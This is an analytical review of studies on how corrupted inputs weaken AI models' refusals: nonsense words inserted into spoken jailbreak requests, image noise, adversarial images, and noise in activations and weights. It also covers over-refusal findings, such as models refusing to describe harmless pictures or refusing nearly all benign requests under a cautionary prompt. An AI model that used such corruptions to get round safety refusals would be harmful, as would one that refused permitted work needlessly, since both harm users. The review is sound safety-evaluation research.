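| Judge's label | People chose refusal | People chose deflection | People chose harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 106 | 12 | 2 |
| Deflection | 1 | 103 | 16 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 23 | 97 |

The judge and the human raters almost never disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal or harmful compliance. Nearly all their disagreements involved deflection, most often when the judge called a reply harmful and a person called it off-topic.

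The sample contains equal numbers of each label, but in the full test the judge labelled 76% of replies as refusals. The human raters classed a tenth of the judge's refusals as deflections. In the full test, that would be about 7.6% of all replies, which is more than the 5% the judge labelled as deflections. Correcting the published rates with the proportions in the table gives these estimates.

| | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful compliance |
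|---|---|---|---|
| None, corrected | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| 50%, corrected | 56% | 21% | 23% |

When requests contain no nonsense words, deflection may therefore be about three times as common as the published rate. After the correction, the lost refusals still split almost evenly between harmful compliance and deflection. Refusal falls by 11.3 points between the two levels, while harmful compliance rises by 5.7 and deflection by 5.5. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake at every level, and 45 replies to requests with nonsense words are too few to test that.

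The judge's instructions add a bias that checking the judge's accuracy wouldn't reveal. Following JailbreakBench, the researchers count an empty reply as a refusal, reasoning that the model has declined to engage. But a model may also return an empty reply because it couldn't make out the recording. Such replies probably become more common as nonsense words are added, and counting them as refusals would inflate the refusal rate just where comprehension is failing. In that case, the real fall in refusal is larger than 12.8 points. This problem doesn't affect the compliance curve, since an empty reply wouldn't count as harmful help.

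The researchers don't report how many replies were empty. In their test of spoken maths problems, most models almost always answered, but three often gave no answer: Gemma 3n (91.0% of the time), the older open model SALMoNN (35.4%) and Audio Flamingo 3 (15.7%). The same three have the highest refusal rates on harmless single-language requests (39.4%, 61.8% and 35.0%, respectively). Some of those refusals may be empty replies. Gemma 3n also refused 95.0% of harmful single-language requests, and some of those refusals may be empty replies too.

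### How relative scores can mislead

The models started from very different rates of harmful compliance, so which one degraded most depends on how degradation is measured. The last column of this table gives the average rise in that rate over the three levels with nonsense words.

| Model | None | 50% | Change in points | Ratio | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.76% | 8.5% | +3.7 | 1.79 | +2.4 |
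| Gemma 3n | 8.20% | 17.7% | +9.5 | 2.16 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 8.60% | 15.3% | +6.7 | 1.78 | +3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 11.07% | 21.1% | +10.0 | 1.91 | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 12.07% | 19.5% | +7.4 | 1.62 | +3.4 |
| SALMoNN | 17.73% | 9.1% | −8.6 | 0.51 | −6.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.40% | 30.6% | +5.2 | 1.20 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 29.20% | 44.7% | +15.5 | 1.53 | +11.9 |
| Voxtral | 48.27% | 55.1% | +6.8 | 1.14 | +5.4 |

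Which model degraded more depends on the measure. Gemini's compliance rate rose by 3.7 percentage points and Gemma 4's by 15.5, so Gemma 4 degraded far more in percentage points. Relative to its starting rate, Gemini degraded more, with an increase of 79% compared with Gemma 4's 53%. Statisticians often compare odds, here the number of compliant replies for each non-compliant one. By that measure Gemma 4 degraded slightly more, because its odds grew by 96% and Gemini's by 86%.

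The ratio is also much less certain for the safer model. Gemini complied with only about 70 of the 1,500 requests at the first level, so the 95% interval for its ratio is wide, from about 1.35 to 2.4. Gemma 4's interval, 1.4 to 1.7, falls inside that range, so we can't conclude from these data that Gemini's ratio is higher. Percentage points are the better measure of how much harmful help a model gives, since each point means the model carries out one more harmful request in every hundred. A ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a safeguard that almost always works has begun to fail.

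A single model can also change the result of a comparison between groups. The researchers write that the open models degraded much more than the two proprietary ones, Gemini and GPT-4o. But in their averages, compliance rises from 7.9% to 14.8% for the proprietary models and from 21.4% to 27.4% for the open ones, so the open models' increase is slightly smaller in percentage points and much smaller as a ratio. Without SALMoNN, the open models' average rises by 8.5 points, and the claim holds in points but still not as a ratio.

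SALMoNN causes even more trouble as a reference model. ImageNet-C's relative score divides a model's rise in error by the reference model's rise, so a lower score should mean less degradation. With harmful compliance as the error and Voxtral as the reference, Gemma 4 scores 222, GPT-4o 114 and Gemini 45. SALMoNN's harmful compliance fell, so using it as the reference makes the denominator negative. Gemma 4 then scores −195, GPT-4o −100, Gemini −40 and SALMoNN itself 100. Gemma 4 therefore gets the best score despite degrading most, while SALMoNN gets the worst despite being the only model whose harmful compliance fell.

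A denominator close to zero can make the score similarly misleading, but without a minus sign to reveal the problem. At the 10% level, Gemini's compliance rose by only 0.34 points. If Gemini were the reference at that level, Voxtral's rise of 7.1 points would give it a score of about 2,100, and a few different replies from Gemini could halve or double that score.

Vision researchers rarely face this problem because blur and noise almost always make a classifier less accurate. Corrupting a request can raise or lower harmful compliance, since a model that understands less can also help less. A refusal benchmark could use a reference model whose compliance clearly rises under every corruption, but there may not be one. Publishing the raw rates and the changes in percentage points avoids the problem.

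### What the models understood

The researchers measured comprehension with spoken maths problems, transcription and topic naming, all on single-language recordings. They also gave the models the harmless half of JailbreakBench in the same 15 language versions, without nonsense words.

| | One language | English and another | Two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 81.54% | 79.32% | 69.76% |
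| Harmful requests carried out | 16.39% | 17.01% | 20.92% |
| Harmless requests refused | 24.6% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Harmless requests carried out | 70.9% | 67.6% | 55.7% |

From the first column to the last, the models carried out fewer of the harmless requests and more of the harmful ones. If mixing languages had only made requests harder to understand, harmful compliance should have fallen by about as much as harmless compliance did, from 16.4% to about 13%, but it rose to nearly 21%. Youden's *J*, the gap between the two refusal rates, fell from 0.57 to 0.42.

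Gemini and SALMoNN show the two kinds of failure almost separately. When requests changed from a single language to a mixture without English, Gemini's harmless compliance barely moved, from 76.6% to 74.4%, while its harmful compliance rose from 2.72% to 7.92%. Gemini still seems to have understood the requests but refused fewer of the harmful ones. SALMoNN's harmless compliance fell from 27.6% to 12.7% and its harmful compliance from 24.8% to 10.67%. Both fell by more than half, as one would expect if the model understood fewer requests of either kind.

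SALMoNN's result with nonsense words probably has the same cause. The researchers link its falling compliance to a rising deflection rate, but deflection rose only from 4.1% to 4.7%, while refusal rose from 78% to 86%. The model scored 3.8% on transcription, solved 2.2% of the maths problems and refused well over half of the harmless requests, so its extra refusals are poor evidence of better judgement.

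Voxtral, by contrast, seems to understand requests well and seldom refuse them. It carried out 96.0% of harmless single-language requests and refused only 2%. It solved 72.9% of the spoken maths problems and correctly named the topic of a recording 73.0% of the time, second only to Gemini. It also gave harmful help with 48.27% of harmful requests, averaged over the 15 versions, a rate that weak comprehension can't explain.

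Even for clean speech, a model's comprehension score depends on the task used to measure it. On German recordings, Voxtral identified the topic 73.7% of the time but scored only 48.9% for transcription, measured by the overlap between its words and the correct ones. Gemma 3n scored 94.0% for transcription over all five languages but solved 2.1% of the maths problems.

None of these tests used nonsense words, so *SpeechJBB* has a refusal rate at each of its four levels but no comprehension rate. Without *C*(*s*), nobody can tell which levels fall in the selective failure range. At the 50% level the models refused 63.4% of requests, but an unknown share of those refusals may be abstentions from requests they couldn't follow. *J* can't be determined either, because nonsense words might also have changed how often the models refuse harmless requests.

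The compliance curve does support the weaker conclusion that the models failed to refuse some requests they understood, even after allowing for the judge's mistakes. Compliance rose from 18.37% to 24.6%, and lost comprehension can't explain the rise because a model can't give relevant harmful help with a request it didn't understand. But compliance gives only a minimum for comprehension. At the 50% level, the models could have understood anywhere from about a quarter of the requests to all of them.

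The researchers also tested how the models interpreted the nonsense words at the 10% and 50% levels. Gemini identified 68.1% of them at the lower level and 32.9% at the higher one. GPT-4o treated 38.3% as noise at the lower level and 89.8% at the higher one. The researchers suggest that the recordings had become too corrupted for the models to assign meanings to the extra words. But the words have no meaning, so treating them as noise is also correct, and a model that did so might still have understood the rest of the request. At both levels, the models seldom gave the words a harmful meaning.

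The researchers also tried telling the models to work out what an unclear request meant in plain English and consider its intent before answering. This should help if refusal fails because a model understands a damaged request well enough to answer it but doesn't examine it. Average compliance with harmful requests at the 50% level fell from 24.6% to 15.2%, but the instruction made the models more reluctant in general. Compliance with harmless requests that contained no nonsense words fell from 63.9% to 19.0%, and GPT-4o refused 89.3% of them, slightly more than the 88.2% of harmful requests it refused.

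Other speech studies show that it is practical to measure understanding alongside refusal. Han and colleagues recorded both for the same spoken requests, though they didn't test different levels of damage. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used harmful content that volunteers recorded in their own voices, in the same five languages. The judge labels whether a reply is safe and, separately, whether it relates to what the speaker asked. A harmless reply to a misunderstood request counts as "safe by accident". GPT-realtime-2 was the safest of the eight models overall, but 9.9% of its replies were safe by accident. Voxtral again did badly, giving fully harmful replies in about a quarter of cases, so its poor result in *SpeechJBB* isn't due only to the synthetic voice.

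Whether a reply related to the request was also easier to label than whether it was safe. Human annotators in *RedVox* had an agreement score of 0.95 on relevance and 0.65 on safety, where 1 is perfect agreement. The safety question had three possible answers. However, a stock refusal can be labeled as related, and the comprehension check that Aloufi and colleagues used has the same weakness.

### Disguise or corruption?

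Inserted nonsense words are an odd kind of "common" corruption, because people rarely say a meaningless new word for every two real ones. The researchers argue that the insertions are realistic because ordinary speech contains filler words, hesitations, irregular pronunciations and new vocabulary that a model may not know. An audio model in daily use will encounter plenty of these, but the fillers people actually use are a few familiar sounds such as "um" and "er", which have probably appeared many times in models' training data.

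The researchers call the insertions obfuscation and took the idea from attacks on text models. In the limitations section, they list hesitations, spontaneous speech and background noise among the things they did not test, but a benchmark of common corruptions would start with these three.

The nonsense words aren't strictly an adversarial perturbation either, because nobody searched for the insertions that worked best against a particular model. All nine models heard the same recordings, and the published rates are averages over every request rather than the worst result from many attempts. The measurement therefore resembles ImageNet-C's, even though the purpose resembles an attack's. The 6.2-point rise is little help in estimating how often accidental noise defeats a safeguard, because this kind of damage may hardly ever occur by accident.

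Inserted nonsense words leave the original words in place, so even the top level need not destroy the meaning. Most of ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as blur and static, by contrast remove or obscure information, and at a high enough level nothing recognisable remains. Research on typed questions found that extra fragments did little harm to accuracy as long as the original ones remained. If speech works the same way, comprehension may have stayed high at every level, which would make the fall in refusal more worrying than the averages suggest.

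The scale is also uncertain, because the paper defines the percentage in one place relative to the original length of the request and in another as a share of the total word count. For a 12-word request, 50% would mean 6 extra words under the first definition and 12 under the second. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which definition was used, particularly because the difference between 30% and 50% was small.

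Speech recognition researchers already have more natural material. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) contains 114 test scenarios meant to cover most of the corruptions that a speech recogniser would meet in use. It measures transcription, not refusal, but researchers could apply graded corruptions of that kind to JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests, using single-language recordings as the clean level. The tested model's replies to the harmless recordings and its paraphrases of the harmful ones would then supply the comprehension curve that *SpeechJBB* lacks.

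## Gaussian noise in images and in a model's activations

Photographs taken in poor light often contain noise, whereas few people put nonsense words in a request. Gaussian noise is the first corruption on ImageNet-C's list. A program produces it by adding a separate random number to each colour value in the picture, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise.

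Researchers have also added Gaussian noise to a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it works. This resembles adding noise to an image, but it disturbs the model's processing of an intact request instead of damaging the input.

### Noisy pictures and toxic text

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tested three open vision-language models on images with and without Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, where colour values run from 0 to 1. This is mild by ImageNet-C's standards, as its code uses 0.08 at the first severity level and 0.38 at the fifth.

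They measured usefulness on MM-Vet, a set of questions about images that covers recognition, reading text, knowledge, writing, spatial judgement and maths. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the model's result is the average. For safety they used 1,200 difficult items from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Automatic classifiers rate each reply for several kinds of toxicity, and a reply counts as toxic if any rating exceeds 0.5. They added noise only to the picture that came with the text.

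| Model | MM-Vet, clean | MM-Vet, noisy | Toxic replies, clean | Toxic replies, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8% | 44.1% |

In all three models, toxicity rose by more points than usefulness fell. This doesn't show that safety is more fragile than ability, because the two scales aren't equivalent. MiniGPT-4 started with a usefulness score of only 26.7, while 65.2% of its replies were non-toxic. The last two columns below therefore give each loss as a share of the model's starting value.

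| Model | Fall in MM-Vet, points | Rise in toxicity, points | Share of MM-Vet score lost | Share of non-toxic replies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 5.5 | 6.7 | 9% | 14% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5% | 6% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 2.7 | 9.3 | 10% | 14% |

Safety still degrades more than usefulness, but MiniGPT-4's toxicity no longer looks more than three times as sensitive as its usefulness. LLaVA shows almost no difference between the two, and both of its changes are small enough to be chance. MM-Vet has 218 questions, so 1.7 points is equivalent to fewer than four correct answers. With 1,200 prompts, a gap of up to about four points between two toxicity rates could also be chance, assuming the two sets of replies are independent.

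The scoring rules differ too. MM-Vet gives partial credit, so a slightly worse answer loses a fraction of a point. The toxicity test has a cut-off, so a reply whose rating moves from 0.48 to 0.52 is reclassified from safe to unsafe. If many replies score near the cut-off, a small change in tone can produce a large change in the toxicity rate.

Toxic continuation also differs from failure to refuse, because a model can politely complete an offensive sentence without refusing, or carry out a dangerous request without using toxic language. InternVL2 gave toxic replies to half of the prompts even without added noise, so the test provides little evidence of how a model that reliably refuses would start to fail.

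MM-Vet and the toxicity test differ most in how they use pictures. MM-Vet's questions depend on the image, so noise hides evidence that the model needs. In the toxicity test, the picture is unrelated to the text, which stays legible. The models' understanding of the words therefore probably didn't change, yet toxicity rose. That is closer to a selective failure than the MM-Vet scores alone would suggest. But toxicity may instead have risen because models use part of their replies to describe clear pictures, and noise left them with less to describe and more attention for the text. Running the same prompts without a picture would help to separate these explanations.

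The appendix to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* breaks down MM-Vet scores by ability, but the scores for single abilities don't support strong conclusions. MiniGPT-4's score for reading text rose from 13.5 to 16.9 when the pictures were noisy. LLaVA's maths score fell from 11.5 to 3.8, which fits a drop from three correct answers out of 26 to one.

### Stronger noise and later models

The appendix also reports toxicity for four later models at three noise strengths. It gives σ in steps of 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. A σ of 30/255 is about 0.12, and 70/255 is about 0.27.

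| Model | Clean | 30/255 | 50/255 | 70/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.4% | 46.4% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Ivy-VL-3B | 29.9% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9% | 51.5% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

All four models became more toxic at each successive level, but the timing and size of the increases differed. InternVL2.5 made three-quarters of its total rise at the first level. Qwen2.5-VL barely changed until the last level, where it rose 6.6 points. Llama-3.2-Vision rose only 3.1 points in total, which might be chance if it were the only result.

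MiniGPT-4's rate rose from 34.8% on clean pictures to 38.5% at 15/255, 44.1% at 30/255 and 46.3% at 50/255, then fell to 44.1% at 75/255. Wang and colleagues take the dip as a sign that noise has a limited effect. The 2.2-point dip may not be real, since the rate on clean pictures alone has a margin of 1.6 points. The main paper also reports the 44.1% found at 30/255 as its result for σ = 0.1, which would be 25.5/255, so the exact noise strength in the main test is slightly uncertain.

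These are proper severity curves for toxicity, but the study measured usefulness at only one noise strength. Its results can't show whether Qwen2.5-VL's late jump in toxicity came while the model could still see the pictures well or after it could no longer make out most of them.

The same test also compares random noise with an attack. An adversarial image made for MiniGPT-4, with no colour value changed by more than 16/255, raised the model's toxicity rate to 53.6%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 30/255 typically changes the image more, but raised the rate only to 44.1%. Reporting the adversarial result as the effect of noise would make the rise look about twice as large, at 18.8 points instead of 9.3.

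### Why random noise should favour harm

Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so it isn't obvious why it should make a model more toxic rather than less. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability of a toxic reply when the model sees image *x*, and let *η* be the noise. If the noise is small,

*h*(*x* + *η*) ≈ *h*(*x*) + ∇*h*(*x*)·*η* + ½ *η*ᵀ∇²*h*(*x*)*η*

The middle term is the slope of *h* in the direction of the noise. It averages to zero because it is positive for half of all noise patterns and negative for the other half. The last term averages to (σ²/2) × tr ∇²*h*(*x*), where the trace, tr, adds up the curvature of *h* along each colour value. Small random noise therefore raises toxicity on average only where *h* curves upwards overall, as it does around a minimum. Safety training on clean pictures might create such a minimum by reducing toxicity for the kind of image it uses. Moving away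 from those images would then tend to raise toxicity.

Wang and colleagues use this kind of expansion to explain why training with noise helps, but not why noise does harm. To explain the harm, their appendix gives only the slope term, which averages to zero, and an inequality in which noise increases the distance between the model's reply and a harmful target text. By their own definition, that increase would make the reply less harmful.

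The small-noise formula doesn't describe MiniGPT-4 well at these strengths either. The average rise should grow with the square of σ, so increasing σ from 30/255 to 50/255 should almost triple it. The measured rise was 9.3 points at 30/255 and 11.5 at 50/255. The valley is still a useful picture of why a model might be safe on clean inputs and less safe nearby, but it can't be used to extrapolate from mild noise to heavy noise.

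### Training on the noise

Wang and colleagues then trained the three models to handle noisy pictures. Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary instructions meant to keep the models useful. Half of the safety examples have a picture that matches the text, and the other half have an unrelated picture or none. During training they added noise to 70% of the pictures, with σ drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.15. For comparison, they trained the same models on VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset, without adding noise.

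| Model | Training | MM-Vet, clean | MM-Vet, noisy | Toxic, clean | Toxic, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | VLGuard | 42.9 | 42.6 | 27.7% | 39.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | Robust-VLGuard | 56.2 | 52.5 | 29.9% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | VLGuard | 28.8 | 29.8 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Robust-VLGuard | 30.3 | 29.8 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | VLGuard | 17.5 | 17.6 | 41.3% | 43.7% |
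| MiniGPT-4-13B | Robust-VLGuard | 26.9 | 27.3 | 16.0% | 16.5% |

The first row is the study's best evidence that safety can be more fragile than usefulness. VLGuard training cut InternVL2's toxicity on clean pictures from 50.5% to 27.7%, but noise then raised it by 12.2 points, nearly twice the rise in the original model. Usefulness fell by only 0.3 points under the same noise. Training on clean examples seems to have produced safe behaviour that held mainly for clean pictures. However, the training also lowered the model's usefulness by 17 points, so developers would be unlikely to release it. Neither LLaVA nor MiniGPT-4 showed the same pattern.

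MiniGPT-4 did best after Robust-VLGuard training. Its toxicity was 16.0% on clean pictures and 16.5% on noisy ones, and its usefulness didn't decline. Most of that improvement probably has little to do with noise, because toxicity fell by 18.8 points even on clean pictures. The two training sets also contain different examples, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the noise. Training on Robust-VLGuard once with clean pictures and once with noisy ones would isolate it.

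The similar results of 16.0% and 16.5% show that MiniGPT-4 learned to handle Gaussian noise at the tested strength of 0.1. It had trained on this noise at strengths from 0.01 to 0.15, whereas ImageNet-C's rules forbid training on its 15 test corruptions. The results don't show whether the model is robust to damaged pictures in general, including those with blur, heavy compression or noise at a strength of 0.27.

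The study's tests with adversarial images suggest that the benefit is narrow. These are the shares of toxic replies when no colour value changed by more than 32/255.

| Model | Original model | After Robust-VLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 59.4% | 53.7% |

Two models improved slightly and one got worse. This shows that a model can appear almost immune to one change to its images and still be highly vulnerable to another. It doesn't prove that the training would fail on other ordinary corruptions, because an adversarial image is a much harder test than blur.

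Wang and colleagues combined this narrow training with a cleaning step, in which an image-generating model turns the adversarial pattern in each image into something close to Gaussian noise. When the noise-trained MiniGPT-4 received the cleaned images, its toxicity fell from 53.7% to 13.6%. With the same cleaning step, the original model's toxicity fell only from 59.4% to 45.5%, about the level Gaussian noise would have produced. Training on a known corruption is a good defence if the developer can first convert other damage into that corruption.

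The same problem would arise with refusal. A developer might use a program such as MulTypo to misspell harmful requests, train a model to refuse them, and then report how often it refuses requests misspelled by MulTypo. The training would help users, and there is no reason to discourage it, but the score would no longer predict refusal of dictated or badly scanned requests. Outsiders usually can't check what a commercial model was trained on, so a refusal benchmark would need some corruptions that its makers keep private, as well as public ones that developers can practise on.

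### Noise inside the model

Activations, which include the hidden states, are the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. An experimenter can add Gaussian noise to them without changing the request. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and colleagues (2025) did this to several open models. Harmful output rose by up to 27%, while chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, stayed largely intact.

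The abstract doesn't specify whether the 27% rise is in percentage points or relative. If a model's rate of harmful output started at 20%, a rise of 27 percentage points would bring it to 47%, while a relative rise of 27% would bring it to about 25%. The figure is also the largest rise found, not the typical one, since the abstract gives it as "up to" 27%.

*Aligned but Fragile* measures both safety and ability in one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers added noise to the activations, added noise to the stored weights, or rounded the weights, each at graded strengths. They recorded harmful compliance, scores on standard ability tests, and how well the model still predicted ordinary text. Harmful compliance rose with the strength of the noise. The researchers suggest that safety training leaves the model on a sharp boundary, where a small disturbance can switch it from refusal to compliance.

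Their measure of this fragility, for noise in the weights, is

Rob(*θ*) = E[*f*(*θ* + *ρv*)] − *f*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the weights, *f* is the loss on the safety training data (lower is safer), *v* is Gaussian noise and *ρ* is its strength. The formula gives the average rise in loss from adding noise to the weights. The earlier comparison to a valley applies here too, with position in the valley now set by the weights. Once training has settled at a low point, the slope is zero, so small noise raises the loss only through the curvature.

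A short second round of training reduces this fragility. Each step perturbs the weights by a small random amount in one direction and then in the opposite direction, compares the two losses, and moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss. In effect, this optimises the model's average performance under noise. That should widen the valley, but it has the same drawback as Robust-VLGuard's noisy images. The model has been trained on the same kind of noise that the measure uses, so a good result under weight noise is no evidence that it will refuse misspelled requests.

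The finding that "reasoning stayed intact" also depends on how much noise the researchers chose. In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) added noise to the hidden states of five open models and measured their accuracy on maths and general knowledge. Accuracy held up at low strengths and then fell steeply. If reasoning generally behaves like this, a small increase in noise near the drop could change an experiment's result from intact reasoning to severely degraded reasoning.

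Researchers also need to describe the noise in a way that allows comparisons between models, and reporting its length as a share of the hidden state's length would help. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers. Adding noise with a standard deviation of σ to each number gives a total noise length of about σ × √4096, or 64σ. At σ = 0.1, that length is about 6.4, which is 64% of the length of a hidden state of length 10 but only 6% for one of length 100. Hidden states differ in length between models and between layers, so the same σ can be a much larger disturbance in some than in others.

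### What a rise in harmful output can mean

A rise in harmful output under activation noise doesn't by itself show that noise damages safety in particular. Suppose a model refuses 97% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, and noise reverses one decision in ten at random. Refusal of harmful requests falls to about 88%, and refusal of harmless ones rises to about 12%. Harmful compliance quadruples, from 3% to 12%, although the noise is equally likely to reverse either kind of decision. This happens because random reversals push a rate near 0% or 100% toward the middle. Testing the model on matched benign requests under the same noise would reveal this.

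A model may also have less chance to recover from noise when refusing than when reasoning. The first few words of a reply often determine whether the model refuses, so noise that changes one of them can change the outcome. A chain of reasoning runs for many sentences, and the model can correct an error along the way. Some of the gap that Shahani and colleagues found could come from this difference rather than from safety training being weaker than maths training. A fairer comparison would use a short task that also depends on the opening words, such as answering yes or no.

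A further complication is that some models can detect interference with their activations, as *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports. Detecting the interference might itself change a model's behavior, much as a person taking a hearing test listens harder than usual. Noise in a photograph doesn't signal interference, since many ordinary photographs are noisy.

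### From activations back to inputs

If activation noise weakens refusal before it weakens reasoning, then refusal depends on a narrower set of internal states than reasoning does. That would be worth knowing because rounding the weights to save memory also disturbs a model's calculations, and does so in every conversation. But the result would be weak evidence about damaged requests, because a damaged request changes the activations in a different way than noise does.

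Gaussian noise differs from a misspelling partly in direction. The noise spreads evenly over thousands of dimensions, so in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, only about one sixty-fourth of its length typically falls along any given direction, such as the one associated with refusal. A misspelling changes particular tokens, so it shifts the hidden states in particular directions, which might align with the refusal direction or not overlap with it at all. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that a random shift left a guard model, which checks requests for harm, flagging 26% to 28% of them, while a shift of the same size towards blunter wording raised the rate to 91%. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that deliberate shifts raised harmful compliance in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on their overlap with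 the refusal direction.

Damaged inputs can also raise or lower refusal rates. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 0.70 to 0.82, whereas the toxicity results would suggest a decrease.

The effect of noise also depends on when it enters the model. A typing error in a request is present from the start, so all the model's layers can help repair it, a process that Garg and Beck traced from the early layers onwards. Noise added halfway through arrives after much of that repair, and noise added at every layer keeps undoing it. However, activation noise leaves the original words in place, so the model can still draw on them, whereas a word drowned out by static in a recording is lost. Activation noise could therefore exaggerate the effect of a mild typo and understate that of a bad recording.

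Researchers could connect the two kinds of experiment by measuring how far real damage to the text shifts a model's hidden states. They would run clean and misspelled versions of the same harmful requests and record the distance between their hidden states at the end of the instruction, where the two versions can be compared. They would then rerun the clean requests, adding a random shift of the same length at the same place. If refusal fell equally in both cases, random noise would be a fair substitute for misspelling, at least in that model. If only the real shift lowered refusal, the drop would be due to the shift's direction, and a test with Gaussian noise would have missed it.

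## Requests shown as pictures of text: DUAL-Bench

Screenshots, photographed letters and scanned forms reach a model as pictures of text. *DUAL-Bench*, the 2025 benchmark in which noisy backgrounds made GPT-4.1 refuse more often, tests how vision-language models respond to such pictures when the words in them are harmful. It pairs each harmful picture with a harmless one altered in the same way. The research on noise and toxic text lacks this control.

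### How the benchmark works

The researchers used an older OpenAI model to write 1,200 harmful instructions, 100 in each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and defamation. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a benign twin of each by swapping the harmful words for harmless ones, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence structure and length. For example, a question about where to buy "stolen goods" became one about "woven goods". A program turned each sentence into a picture, with black type filling the frame.

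Each picture comes in a clean version and five altered ones: one with a photograph behind the text, one with random noise behind it, one slightly rotated, one in smaller type, and one translated into Chinese. That makes 14,400 pictures. Both members of a pair get the same amount of noise and the same angle of rotation, so these can't explain a difference between them. Geng, Li and colleagues had already collected 3,600 image-text pairs for *VSCBench* that look or read alike but differ in safety, and DUAL-Bench extends the idea to altered text.

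The typed prompt is always "Describe this image." The user hasn't asked for help with the harmful instruction in the picture and may have a good reason to want a description, such as worry about a friend's message. DUAL-Bench therefore treats a flat refusal as possible over-refusal. The preferred response is what Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI called safe completion, which here means describing the picture and warning about its content.

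### Results on clean pictures

GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of the harmful pictures but only 0.6% of the benign ones. GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the harmful pictures and none of the benign ones. Among the other 16 models, Meta's Llama family refused an average of 37.2% of the harmful pictures and Alibaba's Qwen family 13.8%, while the Gemini and Mistral families refused less than 10%. None of the 18 models is newer than 2025.

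Youden's *J*, the difference between the two refusal rates, is 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for GPT-5. The task is only to describe the pictures, so DUAL-Bench counts GPT-4.1's refusals against it. GPT-4.1 would be far better than GPT-5 if the models were supposed to refuse the harmful pictures.

GPT-5 models rarely gave safe completions either. The best rate was 12.9%, from the smaller GPT-5-Nano, and the GPT-5 family averaged 7.9%. To produce these figures, judge models first sort replies into direct answers and refusals, and only replies that look like indirect refusals get a second check. That check tests whether the reply contains any description, but not whether it contains a warning. A full description with a warning could therefore count as a direct answer, and a partial description without one could count as a safe completion.

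DUAL-Bench also scores direct answers to harmful pictures inconsistently. Its metrics treat a higher rate of direct answers as better because it means less over-refusal. By that standard the Mistral models do best, since they answer directly almost as often for harmful pictures as for benign ones, with a gap of 3.8 points. Yet DUAL-Bench also defines these answers as unsafe because they carry no warning, and in a case study it calls one of GPT-5's direct answers a safety vulnerability.

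The harmful instructions also vary widely in seriousness. One published example is a request for a stock tip that will make the user rich, and describing this picture without a warning does little harm. Models in the GPT-5 family gave direct answers close to 100% of the time for privacy and intellectual property, but only 75% of the time for suicide and self-harm. A benchmark with more pictures from the last category would make the same models look more cautious.

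### How the task changes the meaning of refusal

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 472 harmful requests into pictures of text. They sent the same pictures to ten open models, each time with one of three typed messages that set different tasks. These are the average refusal rates over the ten models.

| Typed message sent with the picture | Refusal | What a refusal means |
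|---|---|---|
| The harmful request itself | 89% | Correct refusal |
| A request for the steps of the activity shown | 88% | Correct refusal, if the model read the picture |
| An unrelated harmless question | 29% | Over-refusal |

With the same pictures, Qwen3.5-9B refused 100% of the time when the message asked for steps and 10.6% of the time when it asked an unrelated harmless question. Li and colleagues had kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which partly explains the high rates. Even so, the gap between the tasks is so wide that a refusal rate means little unless the report names the task.

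DUAL-Bench's task falls between these cases. A description may repeat harmful words, but it doesn't carry out the instruction. If damage to the pictures made GPT-4.1 refuse less often, that might be an improvement, whereas the selective failure range concerns requests that a model ought to refuse. DUAL-Bench's refusal rate therefore can't serve as *R*(*s*), even at a single severity level. Researchers could measure *R*(*s*) by sending the same pictures with a typed message asking the model to do what the text says.

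The researchers considered asking models to transcribe the text instead, but decided against it because transcribing a dangerous passage means reproducing it, which they think a model should decline to do. A model that declined would fail a transcription test of comprehension even if it could read the picture.

### Does noise itself trigger refusal?

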